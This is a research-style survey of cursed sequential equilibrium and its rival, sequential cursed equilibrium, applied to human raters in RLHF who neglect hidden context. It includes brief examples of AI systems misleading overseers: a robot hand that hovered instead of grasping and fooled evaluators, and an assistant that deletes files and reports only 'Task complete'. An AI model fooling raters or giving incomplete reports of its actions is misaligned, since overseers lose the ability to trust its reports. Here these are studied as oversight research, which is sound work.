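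A cursed player who sees a dirty face draws this conclusion only gradually. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, show that in period $t$ such a player still assigns probability $(1-p)\chi^{t-1}$ to having a clean face. With $p$ and $\chi$ both at 0.5, this probability is again 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 over the first four periods. The evidence here is someone's inaction, which the theory treats exactly like an announcement.

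### Existence, limits and one-shot games

Fong and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind has at least one CSE for every χ from 0 to 1. They first require every player to take each available action with a small minimum probability. Every history then has positive probability, so the cursed Bayes' rule gives a unique belief after each one. A standard fixed-point theorem shows that this restricted game has an equilibrium. As the minimum probability shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit is a CSE of the original game.

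They also prove that if χ approaches 0 and a sequence of CSEs converges, the limit is a sequential equilibrium. A very slightly cursed player's behaviour must therefore be close to something the standard theory allows. The result doesn't imply that every sequential equilibrium is the limit of slightly cursed ones.

If every player has only one possible type, there is nothing to infer, and CSE coincides with sequential equilibrium for every χ. In a single-stage game, CSE coincides with Eyster and Rabin's cursed equilibrium. Players still hold their prior belief when they choose, so the average strategy is correct, and both theories have players maximise the same expected payoff.

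In games with more stages, the two theories can differ even when players care only about others' actions and not their types. Cursed equilibrium predicts no error in these games. In CSE, however, players who misjudge a type also mispredict what that type will do next, so the error can still affect them.

The working paper illustrates this with a public good that is worth 1 to each member of a group if everyone contributes. In a two-person version, each person knows only their own cost of contributing, and all costs between 0 and 1.5 are equally likely. Both first announce whether they are willing to contribute, then decide whether to do so. Contributors pay their cost even if the other person backs out. In the most efficient standard equilibrium, people say yes if their cost is at most 1, and contribute if both say yes. Cursed equilibrium allows the same outcome for every χ.

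In the corresponding CSE with χ at 0.5, people say yes and contribute only if their cost is at most 0.75, which is true of half of all people. Everyone who says yes will contribute, but a cursed listener updates only halfway from the 50% prior to certainty, and so expects the other person to contribute with probability 75%. Nobody would then pay more than 0.75 towards a good worth 1. People with costs between 0.75 and 1 therefore don't contribute, and some pairs go without the good even though both people would have gained from it.

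### How pooling equilibria can fail

An expected action reveals nothing under pooling, so Eyster and Rabin could prove that a pooling equilibrium at one value of χ exists at every value. For CSE, Fong and colleagues prove only that a pooling equilibrium at one value of χ also exists at every lower value. It may not exist at higher values, because it can depend on how players would react to an action that nobody takes.

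In the paper's example, a sender is type 1 with probability 1/4 and type 2 with probability 3/4. The sender chooses message A or B, and a receiver who doesn't know the sender's type responds with L or R.

| Payoff to | A, then L | A, then R | B, then L | B, then R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender (either type) | 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Receiver, if type 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Receiver, if type 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

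The receiver always responds to B with R. After A, the receiver prefers R if the probability of type 1 is above 1/3, prefers L if it is below, and is indifferent at exactly 1/3. At any level of cursedness, there is an equilibrium in which both types send A. The receiver's belief then stays at the prior of 1/4, so the receiver responds with L, and the sender gets 2 instead of the 1 that B would bring.

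In another equilibrium both types send B and get 1. They would switch to A and get 2 unless they expected the receiver to answer A with R. That threat is credible only if an unexpected A would lead the receiver to put at least 1/3 on type 1. Sequential equilibrium allows this, since nobody sends A and almost any belief about it is admissible. Dampened updating doesn't always allow it. The receiver must keep a belief of at least $\tfrac{3}{4}\chi$ in type 2, which leaves at most $1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\chi$ for type 1. This reaches 1/3 only if

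$$\chi \le \frac{8}{9}$$

Above 8/9, the receiver's beliefs stay too close to the prior for the receiver to react as the equilibrium requires, so pooling on B is no longer an equilibrium. Similar bounds of 4/7 and 2/3 apply to two signalling games that Brandts and Holt had earlier run in the laboratory.

A receiver's neglect can therefore change what a sender does, and the change isn't always for the worse. In an example from the supplemental appendix, a receiver tries to guess a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender knows the number but wants the receiver to guess 0.25 too high. If both players are fully rational, the sender can't convey any information in equilibrium, so the receiver always guesses 1/2.

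With χ at 0.2 there is also an equilibrium in which the sender truthfully reports whether the number is below or above 1/12. A rational receiver who believed these reports would guess 1/24 after the low one and 13/24 after the high one, and a sender with a number between 1/24 and 1/12 would then prefer to send the high report. The cursed receiver moves only part of the way from the prior average of 1/2 and guesses 2/15 and 8/15. With those guesses, the sender prefers to report truthfully whichever side of 1/12 the number is on. Both players do better than if the receiver always guessed 1/2.

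## Preference rating written as a game

In a signalling game, an informed sender moves first and an uninformed receiver responds. Preference rating has the same structure, with the model as sender and the rater as receiver. Fong and colleagues note that CSE makes the receiver the cursed player in such a game.

### The parts of the game

The mapping below is an illustration, not a published application of CSE. The notation omits the visible prompt because both sides can see it.

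| Signalling game | Preference rating |
|---|---|
| Chance draws the sender's type | Hidden context $z$, with prior probability $p(z)$ |
| Sender | The model |
| Sender's action | The output $y$ |
| Sender's strategy | The policy $\pi(y \mid z)$, the chance of each output in each context |
| Receiver, who has no private information | The rater |
| Receiver's action | A score, or a choice between answers |
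| Receiver's payoff | Depends on $u(y,z)$, the quality of output $y$ in context $z$ |

The rater's payoff must give them a reason to report what they believe. If the payoff falls by the square of the gap between their score and the answer's true quality, their best score is the quality they expect. If they choose between two answers and their payoff is the quality of the one they pick, their best choice is the one they expect to be better.

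If the model's policy is fixed, the game can give it the same payoff whatever it writes. Every policy is then a best response, including the one training produced. A model that adapts to its raters needs a payoff that depends on their scores. Even with a constant payoff, the model must be a player, because a cursed rater neglects only how other players' actions depend on their types.

CSE also requires every type to have the same options. Language models meet this condition fairly well, because a model can in principle write any string of text in any context. Ordinary sampling gives every string a nonzero probability, so the cursed Bayes' rule applies to whatever the rater reads. If developers cut off unlikely words during sampling, some strings have zero probability, and the rater's belief after reading one has to come from χ-consistency.

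The requirement that everyone sees all past actions is harder to meet. A system prompt is not a problem if it is drawn by chance. But when a rater sees only the last reply in a conversation, the hidden part includes the model's own earlier replies, which are actions. The software installation example from Lang and colleagues has the same problem, because some of what the user can't see is what the assistant did. An analyst can avoid this by treating everything before the visible answer as a single draw by chance. This works while the policy is fixed, because each hidden history then occurs with a constant frequency, but it fails if training changes the model's hidden actions.

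### The nearest published work

In their published article, Fong and colleagues apply cursed sequential equilibrium to signalling games, reputation building, a monopolist selling durable goods, and the dirty faces game, none of which involves AI.

There is some demand for work of this sort. In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, AISI notes that much alignment research represents bounded rationality as a limit on computation. It asks whether other representations would suggest different equilibria in debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. A cursed judge would be one such representation, although that part of the agenda is mainly about predicting how powerful AI systems will behave. A question that fits raters more directly concerns models in which an AI system tries to manipulate the person receiving its information.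 AISI asks how sensitive the results of these models are to bounded rationality and errors.

Researchers have studied other human errors in related settings. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side of a debate an advantage when the correct answer is known. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models correlation neglect, in which a person treats their own information and an AI system's as independent when the two overlap. They count the shared evidence twice and update their beliefs too much, whereas a cursed person updates too little. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reverses the roles by making the human the sender. The human has private tastes and chooses somewhat erratically, and a robot must decide whether to defer to the human's decision about switching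 it off.

The most closely related formal work is by Lang and colleagues, on raters with incomplete information, and its follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025). Lang and Forré propose that developers model what a rater believes happened and treat the feedback as a judgment of that. In their motivating example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered in front of it. Evaluators watching a video approved because they thought the hand had succeeded. A developer who knew this could conclude that the evaluators liked grasping, and could reward grasping from then on.

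Lang and Forré represent a rater's belief as a list of features, each with the strength the rater thinks it has, because nobody assigns a probability to every possible course of events. Their framework takes these strengths as input and doesn't specify where they come from. CSE could provide them for features that depend on hidden context, given the prior, the policy and a single parameter, χ.

### What a cursed rater thinks an answer is worth

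After reading one output, a cursed rater's belief about the context is χ times the prior plus $1-\chi$ times the correct posterior. The value they place on the output is its average quality under that belief:

$$V_\chi(y) = \sum_z \big[\chi\,p(z) + (1-\chi)\,p(z \mid y)\big]\,u(y,z)$$

Because an average is linear in the probabilities, the sum splits into two parts:

$$V_\chi(y) = \chi \underbrace{\sum_z p(z)\,u(y,z)}_{V_{\text{prior}}(y)} + (1-\chi) \underbrace{\sum_z p(z \mid y)\,u(y,z)}_{V_{\text{post}}(y)}$$

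$V_{\text{post}}$ is the answer's average quality in the contexts where the model writes it. $V_{\text{prior}}$ is the average quality the same text would have in a context picked at random. A fully cursed rater judges every answer by $V_{\text{prior}}$.

The rater's error is the difference between $V_\chi$ and $V_{\text{post}}$:

$$V_\chi(y) - V_{\text{post}}(y) = \chi\,\big[V_{\text{prior}}(y) - V_{\text{post}}(y)\big]$$

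It is positive when the model tends to write the answer in contexts where the answer fits worse than average, and negative when the model tends to write it where it fits well.

A reward model fitted to such a rater's choices would learn $V_\chi$. This follows from a result by Lang and colleagues for raters whose choices obey the Bradley-Terry formula applied to believed quality. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, standard RLHF with unlimited data recovers the value the rater expects given what they see, up to an added constant. The condition holds here because the rater always sees the output and never the context. The result allows any belief, so it covers the cursed belief. The added constant does not affect which answers the trained policy favours.

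Lang and colleagues also split the rater's mistakes into overestimation, where the learned value exceeds the true one, and underestimation, where it falls short. They measure both against the true quality in the context that occurred. Even a perfect reasoner makes such mistakes about single answers, because nobody can tell from the text alone exactly which context produced an answer. The formula above instead compares the cursed rater with a perfect reasoner who sees the same text, so it isolates the error that comes from neglecting context.

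### A confident answer or a hedged one

Suppose a model answers questions after searching a collection of documents that the rater can't see. A confident answer is worth 1 if the documents support it and −1 if they don't. The rater compares it with a stock hedged reply worth 0. The developer supplies this same reply for every question, so the rater can't learn anything about the documents from it.

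The documents support an answer 60% of the time. This model handles them badly. When it finds support it tends to quote the documents' caveats, so it is confident only 30% of the time. When it finds none it usually fills the gap from memory and is confident 90% of the time. The correct probability that a confident answer has support is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.18}{0.54} = \frac{1}{3}$$

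The confident answer is therefore worth $\tfrac13 - \tfrac23 = -\tfrac13$, and the rater should choose the hedge. Under the prior it would be worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. A cursed rater values it at

$$0.2\chi - \tfrac13(1-\chi) = \tfrac{8}{15}\chi - \tfrac13$$

which is positive when χ exceeds 0.625. Above that level the rater prefers an answer that is wrong two times out of three.

In the mirror case, the documents support an answer only 40% of the time and the model's habits are swapped, so it is confident 90% of the time with support and 30% without. Given a confident answer, the correct probability of support is now $0.36/0.54 = 2/3$. The confident answer is therefore worth $\tfrac13$, and the rater should prefer it. Under the prior it would be worth −0.2, so a cursed rater values it at $\tfrac13 - \tfrac{8}{15}\chi$ and rejects it once χ passes the same threshold of 0.625.

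| χ | Badly matched model: believed chance of support | Value of its confident answer | Well matched model: believed chance of support | Value of its confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Cursedness pulls the rater's belief towards the prior, which can make an answer look better or worse depending on whether the prior is above or below the posterior. It is therefore different from a preference for confident answers.

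The pull toward the prior changes the rater's choice only when the prior and the posterior fall on opposite sides of the point of indifference, which is 50% here. If an unsupported confident answer were worth −3, the rater would need to be 75% sure that the answer was supported before choosing it. Neither the prior nor the posterior reaches 75% in either case, so raters would choose the hedge at any χ. They would still misjudge how much better the hedge was, and a reward model trained on their ratings would learn the wrong gap between the two answers.

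Choices in the Bradley-Terry formula are noisy, so the mistake would appear in the data as a shift in percentages. If one unit of believed value counts as one unit of score, the badly matched model's confident answer wins 42% of comparisons when raters infer correctly and 55% when they are fully cursed. The well matched model's confident answer wins 58% and 45%, respectively.

Averages over everything a model writes show the same pattern. Suppose each model's own hedged answers are also worth 0. Each model is confident 54% of the time, so the badly matched one has a true average quality of $0.54 \times (-\tfrac13) = -0.18$, and the well matched one has 0.18. A fully cursed rater would put these averages at about 0.11 and −0.11 respectively, because they don't consider whether a model is confident in the right places. If support were equally likely either way, they would score the two models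 the same.

### What the theory predicts about raters

The formula yields several predictions that someone could test on raters who know the prior and the model's habits. (A rater who doesn't know them may make similar-looking errors out of ignorance.)

- Raters should under-react to revealing outputs. With an even prior, swapping the badly matched model for the well matched one should raise the value of a confident answer from −0.5 to 0.5. A rater with χ at 0.5 would raise it only from −0.25 to 0.25. A person who under-reacts to all evidence, including evidence that has nothing to do with anyone's actions, would behave in the same way, so this test can't identify cursedness by itself.
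- The same rater should overrate answers in one setting and underrate them in another, as in the two cases above. A lenient rater would overrate in both.
- The error should vanish when the output reveals nothing about the context, or when the context has no bearing on quality. If raters still misjudge such answers, something else is wrong. A test of this kind could help to show whether the crowd workers in Siro and colleagues' study were simply lenient.
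- Errors should eventually shrink over a long transcript, provided that the rater updates after each turn and χ is below 1.
- When two outputs from the same context point in opposite directions, the order in which the rater reads them should matter, and each should count for more if it comes last than if it comes first.

The last two predictions depend on how the analyst divides the rating task into stages.

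### One stage or several

In CSE as Fong and colleagues define it, a cursed player updates once per stage, but a rating task can be divided into stages in more than one way. If the model wrote both answers before the rater saw either, the pair can count as a single action. If the rater reads the left-hand answer and forms a view before reading the right-hand one, two stages seem more natural.

The choice matters when both answers come from the same hidden context. Take the badly matched model again, but replace the stock hedge with a second answer from the model itself, written independently with the same documents. The hedge is now evidence too. This model hedges 70% of the time when it has support and only 10% when it has none, so a confident answer alongside a hedged one has a likelihood proportional to $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ with support and $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ without. The correct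 probability of support becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.21}{0.6 \times 0.21 + 0.4 \times 0.09} = \frac{7}{9} \approx 0.78$$

The confident answer is now worth 0.56, so a rater who infers correctly should choose it, though they should have rejected the same wording in a stock reply. A cursed rater also chooses it but undervalues it by an amount that depends on the stages. The table uses χ = 0.5.

| How the rater takes in the two answers | Believed chance of support | Value of the confident answer |
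|---|---|---|
| Correct inference | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Both in one stage | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Confident answer first, then hedged | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Hedged answer first, then confident | 0.63 | 0.27 |

Reading order doesn't affect a Bayesian rater's judgment, but a cursed rater treats the confident answer as evidence against support and gives it more weight when it comes last.

This example also shows a limit of the claim that a reward model learns $V_\chi$. Lang and colleagues give the rater a separate belief about each of the two things they compare. When two answers share a context, each changes the rater's estimate of the other's value, even if the rater infers perfectly. A Bradley-Terry reward model has only one score per answer for a given prompt, so that score must be a compromise across the alternatives the answer was compared with. The formula for $V_\chi$ applies cleanly when the alternative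 reveals nothing about the context, or when the rater scores one answer alone.

It also applies when the two answers come from different models whose hidden contexts are drawn independently. Each answer is then evidence only about its own context. The rater's belief about each context is the usual mix of prior and posterior, whether they read the answers together or one at a time.

The number of stages matters much more in a long conversation. Suppose the badly matched model gives a series of confident replies, all based on the same documents and otherwise independent. Each reply divides the odds of support by three. The table shows the probability of support, again with χ at 0.5.

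| Confident replies so far | Correct | Rater updates after each reply | Rater updates once, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.346 | 0.371 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.174 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.300 |

The rater who updates after each reply is off by 0.13 after one reply, 0.20 after two and 0.04 after eight. Because the error grows before it shrinks, an experiment with only two or three turns could wrongly suggest that longer transcripts increase it. The rater who updates once can never go below a probability of 0.3, which is χ times the prior, even after eight replies have made the possibility almost certainly false.

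An analyst could also divide the text more finely. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the theory does not rule out treating each token as a stage. If the evidence is spread evenly over many small steps that all point the same way, the cursed rater's log odds move by $1-\chi$ times the amount the evidence justifies. With χ at 0.5, each confident reply then divides the odds by $\sqrt{3}$ instead of 3. The believed chance of support is 46% after one reply, almost the same as for a rater who updates reply by reply, but after eight replies it is about 2%, half that rater's figure.

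An estimate of χ from rating data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stages the analyst assumed. Suppose a rater reports a 3.7% chance of support after eight replies. An analyst who assumes eight stages would estimate χ at 0.5, while one who assumes a single stage would estimate it at about 0.06. An experimenter could choose between these estimates by asking raters for their beliefs after each reply, though the questions might prompt raters to update more often.

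## Sequential cursed equilibrium, a rival prediction

Shani Cohen and Shengwu Li extended cursed equilibrium differently. In their sequential cursed equilibrium (SCE), people overlook what an event would tell them while it is still hypothetical, but draw the right conclusion once they have seen it happen. A bidder for the coin jar doesn't consider what winning would imply until she wins, and then realises that everyone else thought it held less. The final version of the theory appeared in the March 2026 issue of the *American Economic Review*, seven months after cursed sequential equilibrium (CSE) came out in the same journal.

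Standard game theory assumes that people "look before they leap", a phrase Cohen and Li take from the statistician Leonard Savage. A person works out in advance what every contingency would reveal, and decides once what to do in each. Savage conceded that this is far beyond what anyone can do. Cohen and Li's players work out what an event reveals only after they observe it.

### Coarse sets and conjectures

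An *information set* is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart when it is their turn to move. A rater who has just read a brief answer is in one, because they don't know whether the assistant was instructed to be brief. The assistant knows, so it has two information sets, one with the instruction and one without.

A *coarse set* merges as many of a player's information sets as possible, provided the player has the same options in all of them and the merger doesn't make the player forget anything they once knew or did. Moves by chance never merge. The assistant can write the same texts with or without the instruction, so its two information sets form one coarse set.

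A cursed player acts as if each opponent behaves identically throughout a coarse set. The *conjecture* that a player holds at information set $I$ about an opponent's behaviour in coarse set $F$ is

$$\bar\sigma^{I}(a \mid F) = P(\text{action } a \text{ occurs at } F \mid \text{play reaches both } I \text{ and } F)$$

The conjecture gets the overall frequency of each of the opponent's actions right, given everything the player has seen so far, but it leaves out how those actions depend on what the opponent knows.

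Before reading anything, a fully cursed rater thinks that 30% of conversations carry the instruction and that the assistant is brief 41% of the time with or without it. After reading a brief answer, the rater raises the probability of the instruction to 66%. This is the correct posterior, because the formula applied to a move by chance is just Bayes' rule. The rater also now acts as if the assistant was certain to be brief with or without the instruction, which is wrong but harmless because the answer is already written.

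In an SCE, each player chooses the best action given their conjectures. Like CSE, SCE uses vanishingly small probabilities to determine conjectures about points that play never reaches. Cohen and Li prove that every finite game has an SCE, provided players remember their own past moves and information.

They also allow partial cursedness, in which a player gives some weight to the cursed conjecture and the rest to the correct one. In a 2026 paper that lists six differences between the two theories, Fong and colleagues write this weight as φ (phi) to distinguish it from χ. They prove that if players see all past actions, φ has no effect on beliefs about types, because the cursed and correct conjectures about chance are the same. In such games, an SCE player therefore always holds the Bayesian posterior, while a CSE player updates too little to reach it.

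### The trading game in sequence

The theories make different predictions in the trading game when player 1 answers first. As before, player 2 knows only that the state is 2 or 3, and would lose 1 by trading in state 2 and gain 3 by trading in state 3. The game ends if player 1 declines; otherwise, player 2 sees that player 1 has accepted and then replies.

Player 1 accepts in state 2 and declines in state 3. Under SCE, player 2 sees the acceptance, concludes that the state is 2, and declines, so there is no trade.

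Under CSE, player 2 started with a probability of 1/2 on state 3, and the acceptance should have reduced it to zero. A cursed player keeps a share χ of the old belief, which leaves $\chi/2$ on state 3. Accepting is therefore worth

$$3 \cdot \frac{\chi}{2} - 1 \cdot \left(1 - \frac{\chi}{2}\right) = 2\chi - 1$$

Player 2 is willing to trade when χ is at least 1/2. At χ = 0.8, player 2 sees a 40% chance of a state that player 1's acceptance has ruled out, and expects to gain 0.6 from a trade that always loses 1. (Fong and colleagues' definition requires every combination of types to be possible, and one combination in this game never occurs. Giving it a tiny probability would leave this player 2's calculation unchanged.)

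When both players decided at once, accepting was worth $\chi - 0.5$. This is half its value in the sequential game, because player 1 accepts only half the time, but it changes sign at the same χ. CSE therefore predicts the same choice whether or not player 2 has seen player 1's answer. SCE predicts trade when the players decide simultaneously and no trade when player 2 sees player 1's answer first. In the version with payoffs of 1, $\varepsilon$ and −1 to player 1, Cohen and Li give the CSE threshold as $2\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which also matches the simultaneous game.

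Cursed equilibrium predicts no trade when a player with no stake in the outcome, rather than chance, picks the state. SCE also removes this oddity, because its coarse sets merge whatever an opponent knows, whether it came from chance or from someone's earlier move. In a model of rating, it would no longer matter whether chance or the developer chose the system prompt.

Cohen and Li borrowed part of this from Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium (2005). Jehiel's players sort situations into "analogy classes" and respond to an opponent's average behaviour in each class. The analyst could use coarse sets as the classes, but the average is calculated before play begins and doesn't change with what the player observes. In one of Cohen and Li's examples, an opponent goes left 60% of the time overall but only a third of the time in the states that player 1 considers possible.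 Player 1 would respond to the 60% in Jehiel's model but to the third in SCE. In the sequential trading game, Jehiel's player 2 thinks that player 1 accepts equally often in every state, so player 2 learns nothing from an acceptance and trade goes ahead. A rater who put all hidden contexts into one class would also learn nothing from an answer, as would a CSE rater with χ at 1.

The table shows when each theory allows an equilibrium with trade.

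| Theory | Players decide at once | Player 1 decides first | Players decide at once, and a third player picks the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equilibrium | No trade | No trade | No trade |
| Cursed equilibrium | Trade | Trade | No trade |
| SCE, fully cursed | Trade | No trade | Trade |
| CSE, χ below 1/2 | No trade | No trade | Theory doesn't apply |
| CSE, χ at least 1/2 | Trade | Trade | Theory doesn't apply |
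| Analogy-based expectations | Trade | Trade | Trade |

### A rater with the output in view

A rater who has read an answer is in the position of player 2 after player 1 has accepted. As with CSE, applying SCE to raters is an illustration, not a published result.

The badly matched model is confident 30% of the time when it has support and 90% of the time when it doesn't, so only a third of its confident answers are supported. A CSE rater with χ = 0.8 estimates a 55% chance that a confident answer is supported and prefers it to the stock hedge. No matter how cursed they are, an SCE rater estimates that chance correctly at one in three and chooses the hedge.

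Under SCE, a reward model fitted to such ratings would learn $V_{\text{post}}$, the answer's average quality in the contexts where the model writes it. The errors derived from CSE would not appear in the ordinary task of reading an answer and scoring it. Whether cursedness distorts ratings in this task therefore depends on which theory describes people better. Eyster and Rabin expected people to err less when they observe others' actions, and Cohen and Li cite experiments that suggest the same.

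There is an exception when the AI has also done something the user can't see. Suppose an assistant tidying a user's computer deletes old files exactly when a backup exists, which is half the time, and reports "Task complete" either way. The assistant never deletes files that have no backup, but after reading the report, a fully cursed SCE user thinks there is a 25% chance that it did. This user correctly believes that a backup exists half the time and that the assistant deletes files half the time, but treats the two as independent.

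CSE can't handle a hidden action directly. If the analyst treats the backup and the deletion as a single random draw, CSE predicts no error at any χ, because the user's prior is right and the report gives the user no new information. SCE would also predict no error in that case. It predicts the error only if the analyst treats the deletion as a move by the assistant, so for hidden actions this modelling choice can matter more than the choice of theory.

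### Tasks that require hypothetical reasoning

SCE does predict errors when people have to judge outputs they haven't seen, such as when they write a rubric, a set of scoring rules, before any outputs exist. Suppose a rubric writer must decide whether raters should prefer the badly matched model's confident answers to the hedge. The writer should consider what a confident answer would imply about the documents. A fully cursed writer instead values a confident answer at its prior value of 0.2 and tells raters to prefer it. A partially cursed writer makes this mistake when φ exceeds 0.625, the same threshold as for a CSE rater.

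In sequential cursed equilibrium, a rubric's author may change their mind about the rubric on seeing the first real output. Cohen and Li illustrate this with an example named after Groucho Marx, who is said to have refused to belong to any club that would have him. Groucho would enjoy being a member in one state of the world, which has probability 2/3, but the club admits him only in the other. He applies because he thinks there is a 2/9 chance that the state is good and the club admits him, though the two never occur together. When the club admits him, he realizes that he is in the bad state and pays to resign. A rubric's author who is cursed in this sense would reject the rubric after reading a few answers, while a CSE author with the same habits would see no reason to revise it. An experimenter could test this by asking the same people to write scoring rules and then score real answers.

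Forecasts of what a model will do next are more complicated. Fong and colleagues compare the theories in a game of crisis bargaining. Player 1 is strong or weak with equal probability and either threatens player 2 or does nothing. If threatened, player 2 either concedes and loses 1, or escalates. After an escalation, player 1 either backs down or attacks. Player 2 gains 1 if player 1 backs down, loses 2 if a strong player 1 attacks, and gains 2 if a weak player 1 attacks. A strong player 1 always threatens and then attacks if player 2 escalates, while a weak player 1 may bluff with a threat but always backs down if player 2 escalates.

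In the standard equilibrium, weak players bluff half the time, and player 2 escalates half the time. Under both theories, a fully cursed player 2 thinks strong and weak opponents are equally likely to attack, which makes escalation look safer than it is. Weak players respond by bluffing less. Under SCE, player 2 still correctly judges how likely a threatening opponent is to be strong, and the bluffing rate falls to about 19%. Under CSE, player 2 also learns nothing from the threat and always escalates, so weak players never bluff. CSE predicts this outcome whenever χ is above about 0.45.

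The same distinction applies to a rater who has read one confident answer from the badly matched model and must decide whether to let it answer a second question from the same documents. The correct chance of support is now one third, so the next answer will be confident with probability 70%. An SCE rater gets both numbers right. But a fully cursed SCE rater overlooks that a second confident answer would be further evidence against support, and so values the next answer at $0.7 \times (\tfrac13 - \tfrac23) \approx -0.23$, when its true value is −0.5. A fully cursed CSE rater still puts the chance of support at 60%, forecasts a confident answer with probability 54%, and values the next answer at about 0.11.

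| Value placed on the badly matched model's answer | Correct | SCE, φ = 1 | CSE, χ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer, valued before reading it | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Confident answer, valued after reading it | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.20 |
| Next answer, after reading one confident answer | −0.50 | −0.23 | 0.11 |

Filtering raises a similar problem. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are harmful and a filter removes exactly those. Someone who knows how the filter works must estimate how often harmful drafts get through, without seeing any draft or filter decision. A fully cursed SCE player multiplies the 10% chance that a draft is harmful by the 90% chance that the filter lets a draft pass, and concludes that 9% of drafts are harmful and reach users, which makes the filter appear almost useless. If the same person saw a notice that the filter had removed a particular draft, they would correctly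 infer that the draft was harmful. Under SCE, the error therefore arises when someone has to connect an unseen output with an unseen decision about it, not merely because outputs are hidden.

Unlike cursed equilibrium and CSE players, SCE players also neglect the correlation between the actions of two opponents who move at the same time. Fong and colleagues give an example in which two people each choose *b* or *r* according to their own type, and their choices match 80% of the time. A third player wins by naming the matching choice, or by saying *m* if the choices differ. Naming *b* or *r* wins 40% of the time and saying *m* wins only 20%, so CSE predicts *b* or *r*. An SCE player treats the two choices as independent, thinks *b* and *r* each win 25% of the time and *m* wins 50%, and says *m*. Someone predicting whether two assistants that read the same documents will agree could make the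 same mistake.

### Objections on both sides

Cohen and Li mainly object that CSE players neglect events even after observing them. Their later slides add that CSE players learn fully from their own private information but only partly from public actions. A rater with χ at 0.5 who sees the system prompt uses it fully, but one who instead reads an answer that only that prompt could have produced moves only halfway to the same conclusion. CSE also covers fewer games, excluding, for example, auctions in which people first decide whether to enter, because entrants then acquire private information during the game.

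Fong and colleagues object that SCE players can overlook something much more obvious, that other people respond to what they do. In a game with no private information, player 1 chooses between two moves and player 2 sees the choice before replying. Player 2's best reply gives both players 2 after the better move and 1 after the worse one. Under SCE, player 1 may choose the worse move whenever φ is at least 1/2, because player 1 expects the same reply to either move. This remains an equilibrium even if the worse move exposes player 1 to a possible loss of 100,000. CSE coincides with the standard theory in games without private information.

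SCE also depends on the names of actions. In the signalling game with messages A and B, the receiver chooses L or R after either message. With φ at 1/3 or more, there is an SCE in which every sender chooses B and earns 1, although choosing A would earn 2, because the sender partly expects the receiver to answer A with R, as after B. If the analyst gives the two replies to message B new names, they no longer match the replies to A, so the coarse set splits in two and this equilibrium disappears.

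Cohen and Li acknowledge both problems. They offer a variant, *causal* SCE, in which players understand how their own actions affect what others do. Fong and colleagues suggest forbidding coarse sets that merge different public histories. That would not reconcile the two theories, because the crisis game already meets this condition and the theories still make different predictions for it.

Cohen and Li reply that cursed equilibrium is similarly sensitive to labels. In the simultaneous trading game, an analyst could describe player 1's options as "accept in states 1 and 2 only" and "accept in state 3 only". Both types then choose the first option, so there is no link between action and type to neglect, and trade disappears. CSE has the same weakness because it coincides with cursed equilibrium in one-stage games. Cohen and Li recommend using conventional labels, such as bids in an auction.

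The natural label for an AI output is the text itself, but people writing rubrics may think of it in other terms. A rubric writer who thinks of the assistant as "being brief" can neglect the link between brevity and the instruction. If the writer thinks of it as "doing what it was told", the assistant's action is the same in every context, and neither theory predicts an error.

The objection about ignoring other people's responses matters less for the rater, who moves last, than for the model. Fong and colleagues note that in a signalling game the cursed player is the sender under SCE but the receiver under CSE. Applying SCE to both sides of the rating game could therefore mean treating the model as if its answers had no effect on its scores, which would be strange for a system trained on those scores. An analyst can avoid this by holding the model's policy fixed and applying SCE only to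 the rater.

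## Laboratory evidence on inference from other people's actions

CSE and SCE make different predictions about what happens when people see another player's action before they respond to it. SCE predicts that their mistake will vanish, while CSE predicts that, for a given χ, they will choose as they did when everyone moved at once. Experiments have tested versions of this change with votes, trades and auctions, and people usually did better when they had seen what happened before choosing, which counts against CSE. In other experiments, though, people seem to learn too little even from what they have seen, especially when another person has done nothing.

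### Votes, trades and bids

The mistake is common when everyone moves at once. Cohen and Li cite four experiments, published between 2002 and 2014, that found high rates of trade in games like the three-state game, even though step-by-step reasoning rules out any trade.

A made-up election shows why seeing an event might help. A ball is red with probability 60% and blue otherwise. Three people vote on its colour, and all three win a prize if the majority is right. Two of them have seen the ball. They both vote red if it is red, and each tosses a coin if it is blue. The third voter, who hasn't seen it, can change the result only when the other two disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue. The third voter should therefore vote blue. This gives the group a 90% chance of winning, compared with 70% if the third voter chooses red, the more likely colour.

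Economists call a deciding vote *pivotal*. Someone who votes in advance has to imagine being pivotal and then work out what that would imply, while someone who already knows that the other two have split needs only the second step. Learning of the split doesn't change how a CSE voter votes. They still give red a probability of $0.6\chi$, so they vote red if χ is above 5/6.

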